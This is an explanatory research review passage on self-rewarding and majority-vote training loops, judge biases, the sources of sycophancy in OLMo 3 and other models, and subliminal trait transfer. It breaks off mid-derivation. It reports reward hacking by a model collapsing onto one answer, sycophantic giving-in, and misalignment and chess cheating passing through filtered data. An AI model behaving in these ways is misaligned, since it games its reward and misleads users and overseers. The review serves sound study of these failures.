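Bias here is the model's score minus the true score, with scores running from −25 to 0. On 50 Yoruba-to-English translations that a graduate student scored, GPT-4's average bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 over the ten rounds, and Gemini's rose from 9.62 to 17.6. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes as one about rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and the human scored this translation −11. Two revisions later, the mistake was still there and the human score was still −11,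 but GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0.

The acceptance rule explains part of this growth. If scores contain random errors and revisions don't improve the text, keeping only the higher-scoring revisions tends to select those the model overrates. The gap would then widen even if the grader had no bias toward its own style. The same problem occurs when the self-rewarding loop picks the highest-scoring of four answers. Averaging three scores per answer reduces only the random part of the error.

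*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The exceptions follow no obvious pattern. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own.

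Ten of the twelve judges also chose the longer answer more often than people did. Across all twelve, judges chose it 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. In comparisons of overall quality, the difference reached 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths were similar.

Asking a judge model to explain its verdict is a weak safeguard. When a judge disagreed with the human label, annotators who read only its explanation could identify its verdict 87% of the time, so most of the explanations were coherent arguments for the wrong choice. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a variant of self-rewarding in which the model also judges its own judgments. This might catch careless errors, but it probably wouldn't remove a preference that affects both steps.

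A judge model's bias towards its own model family matters most when it compares answers from different models. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model that judges the four candidate answers also wrote them, so a general bias towards its own writing raises every score without changing the ranking. Only features that differ among the answers, such as length, affect the ranking.

A judge could still favour whichever answer is most typical of the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical defence of the method, treats the self-reward as the log-probability the current model assigns to an answer. If β is 1 and training fits the reward exactly, each round squares the odds between any two answers. An answer that starts out 1.5 times as likely as another becomes 2.25 times as likely after one round, about 5 times after two and about 26 times after three. Like low-temperature sampling,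 this makes answers that are already common more common, whether or not they are good.

### Rewarding the most common answer

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* notes that self-judging has worked poorly in mathematics. Researchers in that field often use a vote instead. The model answers each question many times, and its most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A model's most common answer is right more often than a single answer sampled at random, at least on questions of moderate difficulty, and the method relies on this.

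Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times. Seven responses give 42, which is wrong; five give 48, which is right; and the other four give four different wrong answers. The table compares the weights GRPO would assign using the vote with those it would assign using an answer key.

| Final answer | Responses | Weight from the vote | Weight from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (wrong) | 7 | +1.13 | −0.67 |
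| 48 (right) | 5 | −0.88 | +1.48 |
| Four other wrong answers | 1 each | −0.88 | −0.67 |

The vote makes the leading wrong answer more probable and penalises the right answer as much as the stray guesses. If nothing else intervenes, repeated training will drive the leading answer's probability towards 1. By the selection formula given earlier, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the leading answer by exp(1/β) in each round. Even if this factor is only 1.5, ten rounds raise the wrong answer from 44% to 98% and reduce the right one from 31% to about 1%.

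A penalty for moving away from the original model, rather than from the previous round's, limits this growth. The odds can then never exceed exp(1/β) times their starting value. In practice, this limit can be too high to matter. Researchers have used a β of 0.001 in such training, which makes the factor e<sup>1000</sup>.

On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it tested. If the most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to select it. The paper also found that the level of agreement in a few samples could not identify the problems on which voting would help.

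### From rising accuracy to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, using 32 answers per question. At its peak, the model had roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers.

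The third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems. Accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Because its responses all agreed, it earned close to the maximum reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example, a model that answers "0" to every maths problem and so always matches its own majority answer.

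In such a collapse, the model gives the same answer to every question, which wins every vote but is nearly always wrong. This differs from settling on the most frequent answer to each question separately, because a model that does that could still be right about most of them. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the decline by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

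The method's success also depends on what the model knew beforehand. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several models and subjects with 1,024 training problems each. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models with specialised training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. They also tested self-certainty, which rewards answers the model generates with high confidence. It led to collapse in every setting, which makes sense because a model can raise its confidence in a response without that response agreeing with anything else.

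Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, one of the weaker models, on maths solutions with the reasoning written out before using majority-vote rewards. The model then improved, and it improved more if they had first continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect.

### Predicting which answer wins

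When two answers are nearly tied, the first few votes can decide which one the model ends up with. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability of each outcome. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each answer's score separately, the probability that the second most likely answer wins is approximately

1 − Φ(*g*/(σ√η)).

Here *g* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, η is the effective size of each training step, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The second answer wins 31% of the time if *g* is half as large as the noise term σ√η, but only 2% of the time if *g* is twice as large as that term. Smaller steps therefore make the second answer less likely to win by chance, which is a disadvantage when the leading answer is wrong.

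In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can also change the gap between the two most popular ones. The simple formula ignores this and predicted the outcomes badly. It would have fit only if the training steps had been 12 to 40 times larger than they were. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured these side effects for each question before training and used them in a simulation.

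The simulation was tested on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its predictions, fixed before training began, were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, an answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and in every case it remained the most probable answer.

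The work covers a narrow case. Every answer was a single letter, the researchers trained only LoRA adapters, and nothing penalized moving away from the original model. Results may differ for long written solutions. One model's top-ranked answer was wrong and its second-ranked answer right on 113 of 500 questions. So a method that could identify in advance the questions where the top two answers are close would show developers where a few human labels would be most useful.

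### When wrong votes cancel out

So far, each question has been considered separately, but a model trains on many at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this is why majority voting works as well as it does. In a typical batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question came from that question's own vote, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

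Wrong votes therefore do lasting harm only if many of them push the weights in the same direction. If 100 questions each contribute a push of size 1, the pushes add up to 100 when they all point the same way, but only about 10 when their directions are random. Correct votes all reward sound reasoning, whereas mistakes on different problems may have little in common. As the batch grows, the useful signal outgrows the errors.

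Wilson and colleagues tested this in five models by comparing the weight change that the votes would cause with the weight change that correct answers would cause. A score of 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction on average, though sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1. The team compared more kinds of reward on one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Source of the reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with correct answers |
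|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct answers, with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Separate reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

Random errors in a fifth of the rewards did not change the direction. The same number of errors nearly destroyed the signal when they followed a rule about length, because they then pushed the same way on every question. This explains why a judge's bias toward long answers is more dangerous than an occasional wrong grade. Traits such as sycophancy are also tendencies across many prompts, so the errors of a grader that favors them would add up instead of cancelling. The reward model's score of 0.98 suggests that such a bias may be small in a single step, but a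 loop repeats it many times.

Voting can even correct some of the model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards for 20 steps and tested it on difficult problems, almost none of which were in its training data. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new random samples alone would produce. Training on other questions must therefore have improved its answers to these.

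Training with an answer key still worked better than training with voting. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with an answer key. Over the nine steps the researchers compared, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. The runs were far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy decline. The randomness of the model's output also rose sharply after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not analyse this.

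These findings are compatible with lock-in because the experiments used data differently. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 varied questions for each step, so errors had little chance to build up. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on a single question, or on a fixed set of up to 64. Even in that setup, training on other questions could override the vote on a given question. The initial favourite won 83% of the time when the model trained on each question separately and 68% when it trained on 64 together. This influence did not necessarily favour the right answer, since questions that settled early pushed the others towards their own winning letters.

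Voting is therefore most likely to help when the model already has some skill, the questions are varied and new, and training is short. It becomes risky when a misconception affects many questions, when questions are repeated, or when training lasts long enough for the model to find one answer it can give to every question.

### Making the vote more stable

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su et al., 2025) makes three changes to majority voting. It gives every answer some credit, with more for those that received more votes, so in the example above 48 would still get some credit even though 42 won. If even the leading answer has very few votes, the method gives no reward and makes all the responses less probable. It also reduces the influence of questions to which the original model gave inconsistent answers. A frozen copy of that model sets these question weights before training, so the model being trained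 can't increase them by becoming more confident.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 maths problems and tested it on four maths benchmarks and two with science questions.

| Training signal | Average of all six | Average of the four in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 34.3 |
| Majority vote | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| Majority vote, counted once before training | 43.1 | 40.7 |
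| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Correct answers | 51.4 | 49.0 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that RESTRAIN came within 0.4 points of training with correct answers, but on maths alone the gap was 2.9 points. RESTRAIN made up the difference mainly on one science benchmark, where it scored 80.9 against 73.7 for the model trained on correct answers. On a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, it averaged 35.8, compared with 30.6 for plain voting and 39.6 for training with correct answers. RESTRAIN is clearly better than plain voting, but having correct answers still helps.

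RESTRAIN treats strong agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. This was true on its training problems, where accuracy dropped sharply when the leading answer had few votes. But agreement failed as a guide in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, which suggests that the rule may be less useful for hard science questions.

Other variants use more than the final answer to set the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* rewards a solution if its intermediate steps already point to its final answer, and adds a bonus for exploring less likely steps. This makes it harder for the model to earn a high reward by answering "0" every time. However, the method was only slightly more accurate than plain voting. On 500 maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% with this method and 51.0% with voting.

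Yang and colleagues describe two further safeguards. TTRL-Guard monitors the votes for signs that the correct answer is disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. Co-Rewarding checks for agreement across related questions and takes its labels from a teacher model that changes more slowly than the student. Both reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

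When an older copy of the model does the grading, the current model can't manipulate labels that are already fixed, but those labels also don't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, but training on them produced far less of the weight change that correct answers would have.

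## Does sycophancy grow through model-written data?

Biased grading can reinforce sycophancy in more ways than it can most traits, because users, paid annotators and judge models may all reward an answer for agreeing. Two 2026 studies tracked sycophancy through the training of open models and reached nearly opposite conclusions about its source. Both cover a single pass through training, in which other models wrote much of the data. They can show that sycophancy transferred, or rose at one stage, but not that it would keep growing over generations. Roe and colleagues tracked sycophancy over several generations, but only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

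### What the tests count

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of test. One is a pushback test, in which the user objects to a model's answer to a factual question and the researchers count how often the model gives up a correct answer. The objection in such a test may only express doubt, as in "Are you sure?", or it may argue for a specific wrong answer. Yang and colleagues always used the second kind. A language model invented a wrong answer to each maths or medical question, and the simulated user either simply asserted it or supported it with a claim of expertise, a false justification or a made-up paper.

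In 2023, Perez and colleagues published tests that measure how often a model gives the opinion its user holds. In one item, a researcher named Mark writes that he values work on interpreting language models, then asks whether most of that work is on the wrong track. A model that ignored users' views would side with them about half the time, so a score of 50% is roughly neutral.

The third kind measures social validation. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, includes requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model checks whether each response comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's version of events. Human advisers comforted the user in 19% of their responses to the advice questions. The three models that Yang and colleagues tested did so in 65% to 84% of theirs after SFT.

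These behaviours don't always change in the same direction, so a single sycophancy score can hide differences between them. On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, preference training made one model comfort the poster more often (up from 74% to 88%) but accept the poster's version of events less often (down from 88% to 70%).

Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

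### A sharp rise at the DPO stage

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its model OLMo 3 7B and a checkpoint from each stage, so outsiders can see when a trait appears. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how these checkpoints respond to pushback. The test used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study could answer, and 11 objections that did not name another answer.

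After SFT, OLMo 3 gave up 12.5% of its correct answers when it met an objection. After DPO it gave up 31.6%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning left the rate almost unchanged at 33.0%. The rate depended heavily on the objection's wording, and after SFT it was 0% for one wording and 65% for another. DPO raised the rate for ten of the eleven wordings.

Most of the DPO data came from two sources of about 125,000 pairs each. For the first, GPT-4.1 chose winners and losers among responses from 23 open models. For the second, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. This second method, called delta learning, skips comparing individual responses and relies on the larger model's responses being better on average.

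Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each source separately. After training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the model abandoned 21.1% of its correct answers. After training on the delta-learning pairs, it abandoned 35% according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its detailed results. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

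Reversing the labels also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%, partly because it often ran out of space before answering. When the user named a wrong option, the model still gave in 82% of the time.

Almost none of the pairs resembled the test. Only 4% had more than one exchange, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user raised a factual correction, none of which showed a model wrongly giving in.

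A more general preference for agreement could still have contributed. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia propose this explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). If preference data favour responses that match the user's stance, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and stronger optimisation then makes the trained model agree more.

Blank and colleagues looked for such a preference in OLMo 3's data and did not find one. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. The data therefore favored correcting users who were wrong, but the model still became more likely to give in to them.

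### Why contrast can carry more than imitation

To see what the teachers contributed, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on the same prompts, using other pairs of teachers from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They compared each student's rate with the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's rate to the rejected teacher's. This log-ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the students (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of the pairs, with each teacher's rate in brackets.

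| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.12 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.18 | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 0.62 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.54 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.23 | 6.6% |
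| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.23 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.12 | 0.6% |

A student could become far more sycophantic than either of its teachers. Qwen3-14B gave up 5.3% of its correct answers. A student that learned to prefer Qwen3-14B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's gave up 12.5% before training and 36.5% after, although copying Qwen3-14B faithfully would have lowered its rate.

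DPO can have this effect because it trains on the difference between the two teachers. It implicitly assigns each response *y* a reward, and the reward that best fits the labels is ln(*p*<sub>C</sub>(*y*)/*p*<sub>R</sub>(*y*)), where *p*<sub>C</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected teachers would write *y*. A response that both teachers rarely write still gets a high reward if the chosen teacher writes it much more often than the rejected teacher does.

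Suppose the chosen teacher shows a behaviour 4% of the time, the rejected teacher 1% and the student 12.5%. Imitating the chosen teacher would lower the student's rate towards 4%. If DPO instead adds the full difference in log-odds between the teachers to the student's log-odds, it multiplies the student's odds by about 4 and raises its rate to 37%.

This calculation applies to behaviour that appears in the training pairs, and users rarely object in those pairs. The student must have generalised from other differences between the teachers' responses, but Blank and colleagues don't identify which ones. They describe the signal as spread across the whole dataset, which would also explain why their attempts to filter it out failed.

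The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, which is a teacher in six of the pairs, including all those with extreme log-ratios. Without those six pairs, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.2. The larger teacher is usually also the more sycophantic one, so size or quality could explain part of the effect. Two sets of teachers help separate these explanations, but their results conflict. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student was more sycophantic when the more sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses, even though it was the smaller one. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, the student was more sycophantic when the larger model wrote them, even though it was slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one. The choice of teachers clearly matters, but their sycophancy may not be the only reason.

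The team also trained the SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's full preference dataset with six other contrastive objectives, which all raise the probability of some responses relative to others. For comparison, they used SFT on the chosen responses alone.

| Training on the same data | Correct answers given up | Replies to the objection with no readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 12.5% | 1.8% |
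| SFT on chosen responses | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

All six contrastive objectives raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. The figures for APO-Down and IPO are less reliable because many replies were unreadable, but ORPO had a similar sycophancy rate with almost no unreadable replies. Imitation alone still produced 46% of DPO's rise. However, the learning rate was five times as high for SFT as for DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast.

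Training on more data from the same teachers had a larger effect. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave up 14.3% of their correct answers after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. This increase occurred within one round of training, using a fixed set of responses. In a training loop, the more sycophantic student would also write the responses for the next round.

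### Three pipelines with little change

Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B (which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1), and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. The table gives each score as a percentage, before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Echoed opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
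| Social validation | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises in pretraining and SFT.

A score of 50% is neutral on the opinion test, so the 92% figure somewhat understates how much changed after SFT. Tülu's SFT checkpoint had 92% of the later score but only 83% of the later excess over 50%. OLMo 3's largest late increase on this test came after preference training, when the final stage of reinforcement learning raised the score from 81.8% to 93.5%.

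Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how far each dataset's text lay along it. SFT and preference data had similar averages in two of the three model families, and preference data had a higher average for OLMo 3. But the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

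This is weaker evidence than the tests of behaviour. Preference training depends on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and the chosen ones scored higher in all three families. The measure may also respond to tone or subject matter. For two of the models, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of maths problems about invented people.

Even if SFT is the main source of sycophancy, preference training could still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other preference-trained models wrote a sizeable portion of the SFT data. The SFT stage could therefore have passed on sycophancy that those models learned from preference training. Testing this would require training the same model on human-written examples.

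### Why the two studies disagree about OLMo 3

Both teams tested the same checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, so the model can't account for the disagreement. Much of it comes from how the objections were worded. Yang and colleagues always named a wrong option in their objections, and Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that did this.

| Pushback test on OLMo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | Final model | SFT score as share of DPO score |
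|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 40% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 101% |
| Yang and colleagues, wrong answer named, maths | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% | 88% |
| Yang and colleagues, wrong answer named, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% | 105% |

On the same questions, the SFT checkpoint had 101% of the later model's sycophancy when the user named a wrong answer, and 40% when the user didn't. In the first case, the SFT checkpoint already gave in almost every time, so DPO could hardly increase the rate. The maths questions in the other study left more room for an increase, and the rate rose at both later stages.

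Other differences in the tests may also matter. Blank and colleagues used easy questions and allowed only a very short reply to the objection, usually a single letter. Yang and colleagues used full answers, which give a model space to reconsider its reasoning.

These differences don't explain the small changes on the other two tests. DPO raised OLMo 3's opinion score by only 2.2 points, although the later rise to 93.5% shows there was room for more. DPO may mainly have made the model quicker to drop an answer when a user expresses doubt.

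Tülu 3's pushback rate fell during DPO in both studies, from 11.4% to 7.0% in Blank and colleagues' and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Yang and colleagues'. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with the same prompts, but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27.0%. Preference training can reduce this kind of sycophancy or more than double it, depending on which models write the pairs. Yang and colleagues are right that preference training needn't be the main source, but their average across pipelines doesn't show that it mattered a great deal in one case.

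### Do graders reward agreement?

In the OLMo 3 data, sycophancy rose without any visible reward for agreement. Human preference data do reward agreement, though modestly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to rate how agreeable the responses were in three datasets. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

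| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that people often favoured agreement where it was appropriate. This is truer of HH-RLHF than of Chatbot Arena, where people favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more strongly than with valid facts. A developer's choice of annotators could therefore determine whether the data reward sycophancy at all.

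A small preference for agreeable responses could still matter if training repeatedly reinforced it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. If each round of training multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by the dataset's ratio of wins to losses, ten rounds would raise a 10% rate to 79% with HH-RLHF and 23% with Community Alignment. This calculation assumes that annotators' preferences stay fixed. Much of the added agreement would also be appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these human preferences.

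An Anthropic Claude Opus model wrote scoring rules for an AI grader, with one set for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another for the opposite of each value. Its prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO under each set of rules, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF.

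After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. With a neutral grader, the figure was 37.9%. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. This experiment is the closest of these to a self-training loop, but the effect is small, and the researchers chose values likely to make a grader favour agreement. With 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions.

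Correcting such a grader one bias at a time can also create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Developers who penalise sycophancy would need to check whether another trait grows in its place.

### When users are part of the loop

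The graders' preferences may change as well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models learn beliefs from their users, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn from users they have already influenced. A sycophantic model would fit easily into this loop because it confirms each user's opinion.

Their mathematical model has *n* users and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown number. Each user regularly makes a noisy measurement and reports a belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then collects their updated beliefs, and the process repeats.

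The outcome depends on how much the AI and its *n* users trust each other. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the weight that the AI gives to a user's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight that a user gives to the AI's, where 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable as one's own. If *n*λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> is less than 1, new measurements eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and the result also requires that nobody notices the double counting.

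The team then simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted another copy that summarised the group's beliefs. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. But the copies received no new evidence about the topics, and no model's weights changed, so the simulation can't show what retraining would do.

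Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that real users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, measuring the diversity of the moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six diversity measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

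Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of the model differs from the old one in many ways besides what it has learned from users. Less varied messages also don't show that users had become more certain of their beliefs, or that the model agreed with them more often.

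## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

A model can pick up a trait even from text with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found that it depends on how closely the teacher and student models are related. Their experiments, which *Nature* published in April 2026, cover a single round of training, so they demonstrate transfer but not persistence or amplification.

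### The owl experiment

The main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every request. It tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher receives a few random numbers and continues the sequence.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
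4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, in different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Those control students also trained on numbers, so fine-tuning on numbers does not by itself explain the difference. The preference also passed through program code.

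Misalignment can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, as Scientific American reported. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another test, the researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write out its reasoning on maths problems. They kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, a stricter filter than the final-answer checks in many real pipelines. Students trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of several aligned teachers did not.

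In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used several Qwen models to test traits that are harder to instil than a favourite animal, which one sentence in a prompt can produce. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could not otherwise win. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for control students.

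Skills can also pass this way. When a teacher was trained to count letters, training a student on its answers to unrelated requests raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on that teacher's sampled text learned only the format of the answers, but it learned part of the skill when trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. Every student remained weaker than its teacher.

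### Why the starting point matters

Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think started from the same checkpoint. If the numbers had an owl-related meaning, any capable student model should have been able to learn it. The failures suggest that the signal consists mainly of patterns specific to one model. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models.

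Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. If the teacher has taken a small training step, and the student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, that step moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on.

Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the shared starting weights and *L*<sub>T</sub> the loss that the teacher trained on, for example a loss that falls as the model praises owls more. The teacher's step is Δ<sub>T</sub> = −*a*∇*L*<sub>T</sub>(θ<sub>0</sub>), where *a* is a small positive number. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix that shows how much each output on input *x* changes when each weight changes. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about *J*(*x*)Δ<sub>T</sub>. The student reduces this difference by gradient descent with step size *b*, so its own first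 step is

Δ<sub>S</sub> = *b* E[*J*(*x*)<sup>⊤</sup>*J*(*x*)] Δ<sub>T</sub>,

where E is the average over the training inputs. Multiplying by the teacher's step gives

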